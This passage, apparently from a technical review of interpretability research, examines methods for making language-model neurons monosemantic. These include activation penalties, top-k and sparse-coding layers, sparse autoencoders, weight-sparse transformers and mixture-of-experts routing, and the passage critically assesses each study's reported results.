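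Wang and colleagues' method replaces the activation of each of the highest-scoring neurons with that neuron's mean activation, so the rest of the network must work without the original signal. With replacement alone, training may make the neuron respond even more strongly to compensate. The method therefore also reverses the gradient that reaches the neuron, which pushes its activation toward the mean.

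The improvements were small. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 with tuned settings. On image classification, three models gained at most 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. The gains also didn't closely follow the change in the monosemanticity score. Two simpler versions of the method slightly increased that score in the largest image model, but they improved the accuracy of the two smaller models almost as much as the full method did. Forcing a network not to depend on any single neuron may improve its performance regardless of what that neuron represents.

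In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models from the start of training. They penalized the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers of Pythia models and compared this with dropout, which turns off random neurons during training. The table gives the change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, relative to the ordinary model. The models saw either zero or five worked examples before each question.

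| Model size | Dropout, no examples | Penalty, no examples | Dropout, five examples | Penalty, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | −0.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 410 million | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.2% | 1.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The penalty usually did better than dropout, so turning off random neurons doesn't explain the whole gain. But the models had only a tenth of their normal training, and one of the three tests, ARC-Challenge, was too hard for them. Most of its questions have four answer choices, and every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so small changes on that test mean little.

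Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argue for the opposite approach. They first dispute the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. They used a measure from Gurnee and colleagues that multiplies a neuron's bias by the size of its input weights. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. GPT-2 models showed no consistent relation between size and monosemanticity either.

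This measure treats a more negative bias as a sign of more features in superposition. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, however, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. Both results can be true, because a neuron may need a high threshold to pick out one feature from an input that contains many in superposition. In that case the measure reflects how many features are in the neuron's input, and the neuron may respond to only one of them.

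Yan and colleagues then studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO raised their measure in the early layers of GPT-2 models. Llama models have no biases, so for those they measured how much activations differ between inputs, and DPO increased this too. They also added a penalty that pushes the activations further apart, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the models' answers in tests of toxicity, flattery and helping people reframe negative thoughts. The table gives the average share of acceptable answers over the three tests.

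| Model | DPO | DPO with an L1 penalty | DPO with activations pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 37.0% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 55.8% | 52.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.2% | 50.9% | 53.0% |

Pushing activations apart helped on these tests, but it doesn't necessarily make neurons monosemantic, because a rotation can mix the neurons' meanings without bringing the activation vectors closer together. Yan and colleagues also suggest that their penalty works partly by reducing overfitting, which could improve the answers without changing how many meanings each neuron has. The L1 penalty encourages sparse activity more directly, but it helped less and made the Chat model worse on average.

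The two groups therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. One suppressed unusually strong activations, the other made activations less alike, and neither counted how many features its neurons responded to before and after the change.

Jermyn and colleagues compared toy networks of equal width, with and without the negative starting bias, on a task with 512 known features. In this setting, whether monosemantic neurons reduced performance depended on how many neurons the network had relative to features. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was the same. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did slightly better.

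## Top-k and sparse-coding layers in language models

Despite the negative result Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023, several groups have built top-k selection or sparse coding into small language models. The neurons in these models usually score higher on interpretability tests than those of ordinary models, but every design either predicts text less well or needs wider layers.

### A gate that training uses and then discards

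Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, trained a language model with a k-winners-take-all gate and then removed the gate. The finished model is an ordinary transformer and takes no extra computation to run. They wanted neurons to specialize while the gate limited how many could be active, and to stay specialized after it was removed.

The model has eight layers and about 3.6 million parameters, including the gates. It was trained on TinyStories, two million synthetic stories written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Learned gating weights score the relevance of each MLP neuron and each unit of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The gate keeps the k units with the highest scores.

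In an ordinary top-k layer, losing units receive no gradient. Ferrao and colleagues avoid this by making a hard choice in the forward pass but calculating gradients as if the gate had used the soft weights

wᵢ = exp((xᵢ − γ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((xⱼ − γ)/T).

Here xᵢ is a unit's score, γ is the midpoint between the kth and (k+1)th largest scores, and T is the difference between those two scores. Suppose four units score 3, 2, 1.5 and 0, and k is 2. The forward pass keeps the first two. T is 0.5, so the soft weights are 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.002, and the third unit can still learn even though the forward pass drops it. γ cancels out of the formula, so only T affects how the scores become weights. This choice of T always makes the weight of the lowest-scoring unit kept about 2.7 times that of the highest-scoring unit dropped.

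During training, the network processes two versions of each token's vector in parallel. All units contribute to the clean version, and only the selected units contribute to the ablated one. The loss is the sum of the two versions' next-token losses. The clean loss trains the network to work without the gate, while the ablated loss falls when a few units carry most of what the network needs for each token. In the local variant, each layer selects its own units. The global variant runs the whole network, selects units for every layer at once, and then runs the network again.

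The researchers measured circuit size on sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". An automated method removed every connection that made little difference to the output, which left 79 connections in the ordinary model. That model had a perplexity of 5.73 on TinyStories. The table gives the results for the gated models.

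| k | Connections, local | Connections, global | Perplexity, local | Perplexity, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 70 | 6.47 | 6.97 |
| 4 | 30 | 41 | 6.58 | 6.73 |
| 2 | 54 | 30 | 6.55 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 36 | 38 | 6.58 | 6.49 |

Every gated model has a smaller circuit than the ordinary one, but a tighter limit doesn't reliably make the circuit smaller. With the local gate, the count rises from 30 to 54 when k falls from 4 to 2, then drops to 36. Differences between training runs may explain some of this. A circuit can also be small because the model is bad at the task. If a model ignores the names, removing the connections that carry them changes nothing. The results don't include each model's accuracy on the task, so this remains possible.

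Ferrao and colleagues report that perplexity rises by no more than 20%, but the increases in their table range from 13% to 22%, the largest being from 5.73 to 6.97. The gates increase loss by 0.12 to 0.20 nats, while most softmax linear unit models had losses within about 0.01 nats of those of ordinary models.

The evidence about individual neurons is more limited. The researchers calculated explanation scores for only one gated model, the global one with k = 2, and the average rose from 0.41 to 0.46. They also used neuron graphs to count how many types of token each neuron responds to. The count fell from 7 or 8 to between 3 and 6 in the last four layers, but didn't fall in the first four.

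In the paper's subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", "Less Sparsity" refers to a higher L1 norm, which the methods section defines as a normalized sum of the model's weights. The norm rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. It depends on how large the weights are as well as how many are non-zero, so doubling every weight would double it without adding any connections. The increase therefore doesn't show that more neurons fire on each token, or that interpretable neurons can do without sparse activity.

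### Top-k selection in a very wide layer

*Sparse Transformer* keeps the top-k rule in place after training and compensates for it with many more neurons. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

V_in gives each neuron its drive, and each column of V_out is the vector that one neuron adds to the token when it fires, so the output is a weighted sum of at most K of these vectors. The transformer has five layers and represents each token with 256 numbers. Each layer has 256 × M neurons, where M is a width multiplier.

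The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, one for each combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five limits on how many neurons per layer could be active on a token (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). For the interpretability tests, they chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead. At twice that width, 22.9% were dead, even though training regularly re-initialised neurons that almost never fired.

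The table compares AutoInterp scores for this model and three dense ones. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the top-k model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the top-k model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

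Making the dense layer 32 times as wide raises its score by 0.10, and adding the top-k rule at that width raises it by another 0.20. The top-k model's interval doesn't overlap with any of the others, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some of the gap might arise because the neurons fire rarely, not because they have few meanings. One of the 20 neurons examined by hand responds to dizziness. Ten random passages on which it does not fire will almost never mention dizziness, so even a rough description can separate them from passages on which it does. A neuron in a dense layer may fire on a large share of tokens, and a short description of the contexts where it fires most strongly gives little information about the rest. A stricter test would compare neurons that fire equally often, or choose inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones.

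The 20 neurons come from all five layers and fire on between 0.01% and 0.45% of tokens. The researchers gave each one a single description, such as verbs of planning, the moral at the end of a story, or loud noises. They also show examples at about a half and a tenth of each neuron's maximum activation. Some descriptions also fit these weaker examples. The neuron for morals fires most strongly on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson" and weakly on "that" in "learned that", which is a closely related use. Other descriptions fit less well, such as that of a neuron that fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful – a rainbow". At a tenth of its maximum, this neuron fires on words such as "that", "it" and "in", where the connection is much harder to see.

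### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

*Sparse Transformer* also looks for the neurons behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small group that could reproduce it. They used two ratios:

F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model) and C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model).

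F is 1 if the circuit reproduces the full probability by itself, and C is 0 if the prediction disappears without the circuit. A circuit of eleven neurons had F = 0.96 and C = 0.20. Some of these neurons respond to "for", "something" and "to", and others to hunger or to named characters. Those in later layers promote verbs, including "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This is some evidence that the neuron does what its description suggests, though ReLU never produces a negative activation in normal use.

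Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached F = 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer (median 12, range 3 to 49). These circuits can be incomplete, however. Three neurons almost fully reproduce the prediction that someone who has brushed her hair looks in the "mirror", but removing them leaves about 90% of the probability intact, evidently because other neurons can support the same prediction.

The model has about 41,000 neurons, but at most 8 can be active per token in each of five layers, so a circuit for a ten-token prompt can include at most 400. Small circuits are therefore partly a result of the top-k rule. The study also has no dense model for comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control an ordinary language model's behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement. Their models and tasks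 were different, so the gap between 12 and 100 neurons can't be attributed to top-k, but their result shows that dense models can also have fairly small circuits.

### The price in width

The researchers fitted a formula for how the loss depends on width and sparsity:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by 2.6%, while doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by only 1.0%. A modest increase in width can therefore make up for a large cut in activity. Suppose a model has M = 8 and K = 64, which gives a predicted loss of 1.472 nats. Cutting K to 8 raises this to 1.519. To bring it back down, M has to grow by a factor of

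8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3,

which takes the layer from 2,048 neurons to about 4,650. An eighth as many neurons are active, in a layer a little over twice as wide.

This exchange rate is approximate, because the 95% intervals for the two exponents allow a factor from about 1.9 to 3.0. The formula predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the predicted difference between K = 64 and K = 8 at the same width. The formula also has no lower limit, so it predicts a loss close to zero for a wide enough layer, although no model can predict text perfectly. It is safer to use the formula only within the range of models the researchers trained.

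The factor of 2.3 also applies only between two top-k models. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, compared with 8,192 for the top-k model, so going from no limit to eight active neurons required eight times the width.

This extra width also adds computation, because the layer must calculate every drive to find the eight largest. This takes 256 × 8,192, or about 2.1 million, multiplications per token. Adding up the winners' vectors takes only about 2,000 more if the hardware can skip inactive neurons. The dense layer needs about 0.5 million multiplications for both steps. At equal loss, the top-k layer takes about four times as much computation, or eight times if the hardware can't skip anything.

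*Sparse Transformer* suggests that such wide layers are practical because mixture-of-experts models already use layers 8 to 64 times as wide without a matching rise in computation. Those models run only a few blocks of neurons on each token, and they select whole blocks without calculating the drive of every neuron. A layer that selects individual neurons doesn't automatically reduce computation in the same way.

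### Compressing the sparse layer

The wide layer can also help show how polysemantic neurons form. The researchers used the third of the main model's five layers as a teacher and trained a dense student layer to reproduce its outputs. The student had 1,024 neurons, one-eighth as many as the teacher, and no limit on activity. It reproduced the teacher's outputs well, with a normalized squared error of 0.078.

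They then measured how strongly each student neuron fires, on average, when a given teacher neuron is active. For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons account for 80% of this activity. A typical student neuron draws 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combines four unrelated teacher neurons. The first responds to "own" and promotes body parts, the second responds to "they" and promotes verbs, the third responds to "together" and promotes words such as "again", and the fourth responds to "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

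If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses about 20 student neurons, there are about 164,000 links, or about 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The figure of 150 therefore mostly follows from the 20 and the difference in the number of neurons. The 20 is more informative, because random spreading would have linked each teacher neuron to many more student neurons.

These links show which neurons are active together, not which student neurons encode which teacher neurons. Up to eight teacher neurons fire on each token, so a student neuron that responds to one of them also appears linked to the others. The same problem affects the finding that teacher neurons that often fire together had more similar student neurons than those that rarely do. The researchers interpret this as dense neurons absorbing features that occur together, but two teacher neurons that always fired together would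 have identical links by definition, whatever the student had learned.

Another test compared each student neuron's weights with an average of its teacher neurons' weights, taken in proportion to their links. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A polysemantic neuron's weights are thus roughly a blend of the weights of the sparse neurons it stands in for.

The student learned by minimizing squared error, which doesn't favor merging features the way Bricken and colleagues describe for cross-entropy. A shortage of neurons was apparently enough to produce polysemantic ones. This supports the superposition explanation with features that a network learned from text, whereas earlier tests relied on features researchers had made up.

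### Reconciling the result with 2023

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons could be polysemantic even when only one was active at a time, yet a model with eight active neurons does well. Several differences between the two designs could explain this, but no one seems to have compared them directly.

One is the supply of neurons. According to the cross-entropy argument, merging features into one neuron helps mainly when neurons are scarce, and the top-k model has 8,192 neurons per layer to describe simple stories. The stories have a small vocabulary, few topics and a limited range of plots, so they probably contain far fewer features than ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that a model of this size cannot learn neurons for abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

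Allowing eight active neurons instead of one might also make it easier to give each neuron a single meaning. A token in a story can be a verb, follow a character's name and belong to a sad scene at once. A layer with one active neuron must use that neuron to represent the whole combination or leave something out. Choosing one neuron from 8,192 can convey at most 13 bits, while choosing eight can convey about 89. Under the entropy formula from the previous section, there is less to gain from making each neuron cover several features when the firing pattern can carry more information.

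The measures differ too. A score of 0.866 is compatible with many polysemantic neurons. If monosemantic neurons scored 0.95 on average and polysemantic ones 0.65, a model with 28% polysemantic neurons would score 0.866. Bricken and colleagues also didn't claim that every neuron would be polysemantic, so the two findings don't contradict each other. *Sparse Transformer* shows that neurons in a wide top-k layer can be much more interpretable on easy text, but all 35 models used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the scores would vary from run to run.

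### Top-k on web text

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, tried a related design on harder text, training models with up to 24 layers on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied top-k to the vector that each layer passes to the next, not to the MLP neurons. In their largest model, at most 64 of this vector's 2,048 entries could be non-zero. They left the last two layers dense because restricting them hurt performance. In a smaller model with eight layers, leaving those two dense lowered perplexity from 19.4 to 16.1.

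The limit takes full effect only after the first fifth of training. Until then, each losing entry keeps a fraction α of its value, and α falls steadily from 1 to 0. Makhzani and Frey lower k during training for a similar purpose.

To measure selectivity, Takahashi and colleagues calculated how each entry's activation is distributed over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If token d accounts for a share p_d of the total, the entropy is

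H = −Σ p_d ln p_d,

and e^H is roughly the number of tokens over which the activation is spread. In the early layers of the ordinary model, H was about 9.4, which corresponds to 12,000 tokens. In the top-k models it was between 6 and 7 in every restricted layer, or about 400 to 1,100 tokens. A second measure, based on how similar in meaning the strongest tokens are, also fell.

This comparison favours the top-k model because the axes of the vector between layers in an ordinary transformer are largely arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect its individual entries to be selective. Top-k gives the vector a privileged basis. A fairer baseline would be the ordinary model's MLP neurons, which also have a privileged basis. Low entropy also doesn't distinguish an entry that responds to 500 related tokens from one that responds to two unrelated groups of 250.

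Some evidence indicates that individual entries affect the output as their descriptions suggest. Takahashi and colleagues added a constant to one entry that responds to "work" and had the model continue "Once upon a time". The continuation was about a power plant, a challenging project and engines. Doing the same to an entry for numbers produced little more than a string of number words, so the change also disrupted the model's grammar.

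The table compares the largest ordinary and top-k models with an ordinary model of half the width. All three have 24 layers.

| Model | Width | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| Top-k | 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The top-k model has almost the same perplexity as an ordinary model half as wide, but it does much worse than that narrower model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy there is about half that of an ordinary model of the same width as itself, and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Takahashi and colleagues' conclusion that top-k does not materially degrade performance is fair for some of their tests, such as Winogrande, where the scores are 53.2% and 52.3%, but not for perplexity or ARC-Easy.

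### A layer that performs sparse coding

Top-k does not account for how much neurons overlap. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) replaced the MLP layer with a sparse-coding step in which neurons inhibit each other according to their overlap. The model belongs to the CRATE family of transformers. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) had already described a CRATE language model with the same layout as a 60-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

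The layer treats the token's vector z as a signal and finds a sparse code for it with a dictionary D. It starts with every neuron at zero and takes two steps:

a₁ = ReLU(η Dᵀz − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ + η(Dᵀz − DᵀD a₁) − ηλ)

As in the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), Dᵀz contains the drives and λ is the penalty on activity. The step size is η, and Bai and Ma set both λ and η to 0.1. The first step is an ordinary layer with a threshold. In the second step, the inhibition comes from DᵀD, which contains the overlaps between dictionary elements. The layer then outputs Da₂.

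Two small steps may be too few for much competition between elements. In the earlier example with three elements of length 1, the drives were 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the second element wasn't actually present.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| After step 2 | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.076 |
| LCA at rest | 0.900 | 0 | 0.400 |

After two steps, neuron 2 still has 76% of neuron 1's activity, down from 78% after one. More steps would eventually silence it. The competition could be stronger in a trained model, because the elements can be longer than 1 and many more neurons can be active at once. Still, a design based on sparse coding doesn't necessarily produce a sparse code.

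CRATE's neurons were active more often than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma attribute this to how each layer updates the token's vector. GPT-2 adds the MLP's output to the vector, so the neurons only have to represent a change. CRATE replaces the vector with Da₂, so everything that later layers use has to pass through the neurons. Unlike an ordinary MLP, the CRATE layer therefore has something like the reconstruction goal of Olshausen and Field's model.

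Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with 1 to 12 layers on 100 to 160 billion tokens. They scored neurons with the method of Bills and colleagues. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100, for three choices of test text.

| Layers | Top and random texts: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random texts only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short excerpts: CRATE / GPT-2 |
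|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher on every measure in models with two or more layers, but lower on all of them in one-layer models. Bai and Ma highlight a 103% improvement, from 3.1 to 6.4 on random texts in the six-layer models. Both scores are very low, corresponding to correlations of 0.03 and 0.06. In the largest models, the gain on the other two measures is less than half a point.

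The gain in some small models also depends on the scoring model. Most of the results come from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When Bai and Ma repeated the first test with the 70-billion-parameter version, the two-layer CRATE model's lead fell from 3.4 points to about 0.2, and the three-layer model's from 4.6 to 1.6. The six-layer model's lead hardly changed. Bai and Ma consider their conclusions unaffected, but these results suggest that a weak scoring model can exaggerate CRATE's lead.

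CRATE also predicts text less accurately than GPT-2. Its loss was 4.06 nats with one layer, 3.55 with two and 3.46 with three, compared with 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11 for GPT-2. The three-layer gap of 0.35 nats makes CRATE's perplexity 42% higher, and even the two-layer GPT-2 does better than the three-layer CRATE. Lower performance doesn't seem to explain the interpretability gain, because CRATE's interpretability scores rose during training as its loss fell. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse coding, because CRATE also uses one matrix in its attention layers where GPT-2 uses three, and uses the same dictionary to compute its drives and to produce its output. The 12-layer CRATE therefore has 81 million parameters, compared with GPT-2's 124 million.

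The 12-layer model is the largest CRATE language model Bai and Ma tested, and no one seems to have published a neuron-level test of a larger one. Such a test is important because CRATE's lead narrows at 12 layers.

Bai and Ma also tested whether a sparse autoencoder could improve on CRATE's neurons. On the short excerpts, which they regard as the measure most focused on monosemanticity, the autoencoder's features scored 17.9 in the one-layer model, compared with 10.1 for the neurons. In the three-layer model, the features averaged 16.4 and the neurons 11.2. The improvement across all the layers tested was nearly as large as for GPT-2, so CRATE's neurons probably still mixed features that a sparse autoencoder could separate.

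## Sparse weights, sparse experts and dictionaries fitted after training

The layers described so far make neurons compete inside the model, so using them requires training a new model and accepting a higher loss or a wider network. Researchers can also look for sparse, readable parts by fitting a dictionary to a trained model, removing most of a model's weights, routing each token to a few blocks of neurons, or searching an ordinary model for the few neurons that matter in a given task.

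### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies Olshausen and Field's idea to a network's activations instead of pixels. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each learned feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x′ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and each direction dᵢ has length 1. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

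|x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Fixing the length of the directions closes the loophole in sparse coding, where elements could grow while their coefficients shrank.

Olshausen and Field solved an optimization problem for every image patch, and overlapping elements suppressed one another during the process. The autoencoder makes a single pass with no inhibition between features, so its encoder has to learn weights and thresholds that separate overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because a more powerful search might recover features that the transformer itself cannot extract from its own activations. The encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so the transformer could plausibly extract the features the encoder finds.

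In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Bricken et al. trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer, and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features for its 512 neurons. In blinded ratings of interpretability, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and they considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, a language model was given a description of each feature or neuron and predicted which next tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is informative because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the activations' effects on the output.

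No single neuron isolates the feature for Arabic script. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity resembles it most responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, with different random starting weights, found a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another dictionary, most of the features they could interpret responded to single tokens. Features that respond to more than single tokens therefore depend on what the transformer learned as well as on patterns in the text.

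The dictionary doesn't account for everything the layer does. When its reconstruction replaces the layer's real activations, the model keeps 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, the model keeps 94.5%.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether good scores show that a dictionary has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present at once on average. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

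When all 3,200 features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each input, found 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these autoencoders, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, found three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k autoencoder found 43% and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a serious weakness, because superposition is most likely to hide rare features.

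Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with versions that had restricted or random parts. In the most successful version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance and had an AutoInterp score of 0.87, compared with 85% and 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It did as well as the fully trained autoencoder on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

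These directions are less random than they sound. A direction of length 1 that has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along some perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can move each direction considerably closer to a real feature. The encoder was also trained.

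Fixing a part completely hurt performance more. Explained variance fell to 58% with random directions and 60% with random encoder weights. With random encoder weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on AutoInterp, even though the autoencoder had the same target number of active features. Rare firing alone therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, which is somewhat reassuring for the wide top-k model in *Sparse Transformer*.

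Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The criticism matters most for dictionaries because a separate network creates their features, so a feature can have a clear description even if the original model doesn't use it. A top-k layer avoids this problem because its neurons are part of the model.

### Sparse weights

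In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI, mainly limiting connections rather than activity. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. The matrices started dense, and the researchers gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. The models also kept about a quarter of their activations at each place where the researchers limited activity.

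A network that spreads a feature over ten neurons needs connections to and from all ten. When connections are scarce, using one neuron for the feature leaves more connections for other purposes. Sparse weights therefore discourage superposition without requiring neurons to suppress one another.

The researchers measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They allowed a task loss of 0.15, fixed each removed unit at its average activation, and counted the connections that remained. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

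The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model recognizes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list dilutes this average, so the model should sometimes close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted behavior outside the original examples, which is better evidence for it than circuit size alone.

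When their experiments held the number of weights constant, a moderate limit on activity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but a stricter limit made it worse. Making the weights sparser also concentrated activity in fewer entries of the vector passed between layers. Models with sparse weights could have more active neurons before their features became polysemantic.

Even with so few connections, only some units in the circuits are monosemantic across all the training text. In more complex tasks, several units may jointly represent a concept while also serving other functions.

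In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) independently studied OpenAI's released model. He looked for units that respond to a Python construct but not to its keyword alone, for example to a "break" statement but not to the word "break" in a comment. At one strict setting in the sixth of eight layers, 10 of the 16 units for six simple statements passed this test, compared with none of the 36 for built-in names such as "print". These units are entries in the MLP layer's output, not its neurons, and Wilam didn't test the effect of removing them. The result suggests some parts of the model represent syntax rather than spelling, but a unit could pass the test and still respond to several constructs.

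The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors handle scattered weights as poorly as scattered activations. The researchers haven't been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable dense ones.

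They have therefore tried using a weight-sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach again raises the question of whether the translation captures what the dense model computes.

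### Sparse experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Its output is

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ Vⱼ zⱼ,

where zⱼ contains the activations of the neurons in expert j, Vⱼ turns them into an output, and ωⱼ is the weight that the router gives the expert. The weight is zero for experts that the router doesn't select. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that this is equivalent to one wide MLP layer in which most blocks of neurons are inactive. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the layer has 16,384 neurons. If the router selects two experts, the layer has to calculate only 4,096 drives, which avoids the main cost of the top-k layer in *Sparse Transformer*.

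Their model, MoE-X, makes two changes to this design. Its experts use ReLU, so many neurons within a selected expert are exactly zero. Its router also favours the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert, it treats the drives in each one as samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which it estimates from the token and the expert's weights. The expected number of active neurons is then

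D · Φ(μ/σ),

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below its argument. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons, and a ratio of −2 predicts about 47.

The researchers first trained models on written records of chess games, because the positions of the pieces give known features to look for. Coverage uses the F1 score to measure how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. The models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

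| Layer | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU scored lower than GeLU on both measures, which is further reason to doubt that its advantage in the blinded ratings holds under other tests. Almost all of the gain in coverage came from using experts at all. Some of that gain may reflect the larger number of neurons, because coverage is based on the best neuron for each property and the mixtures have four times as many neurons.

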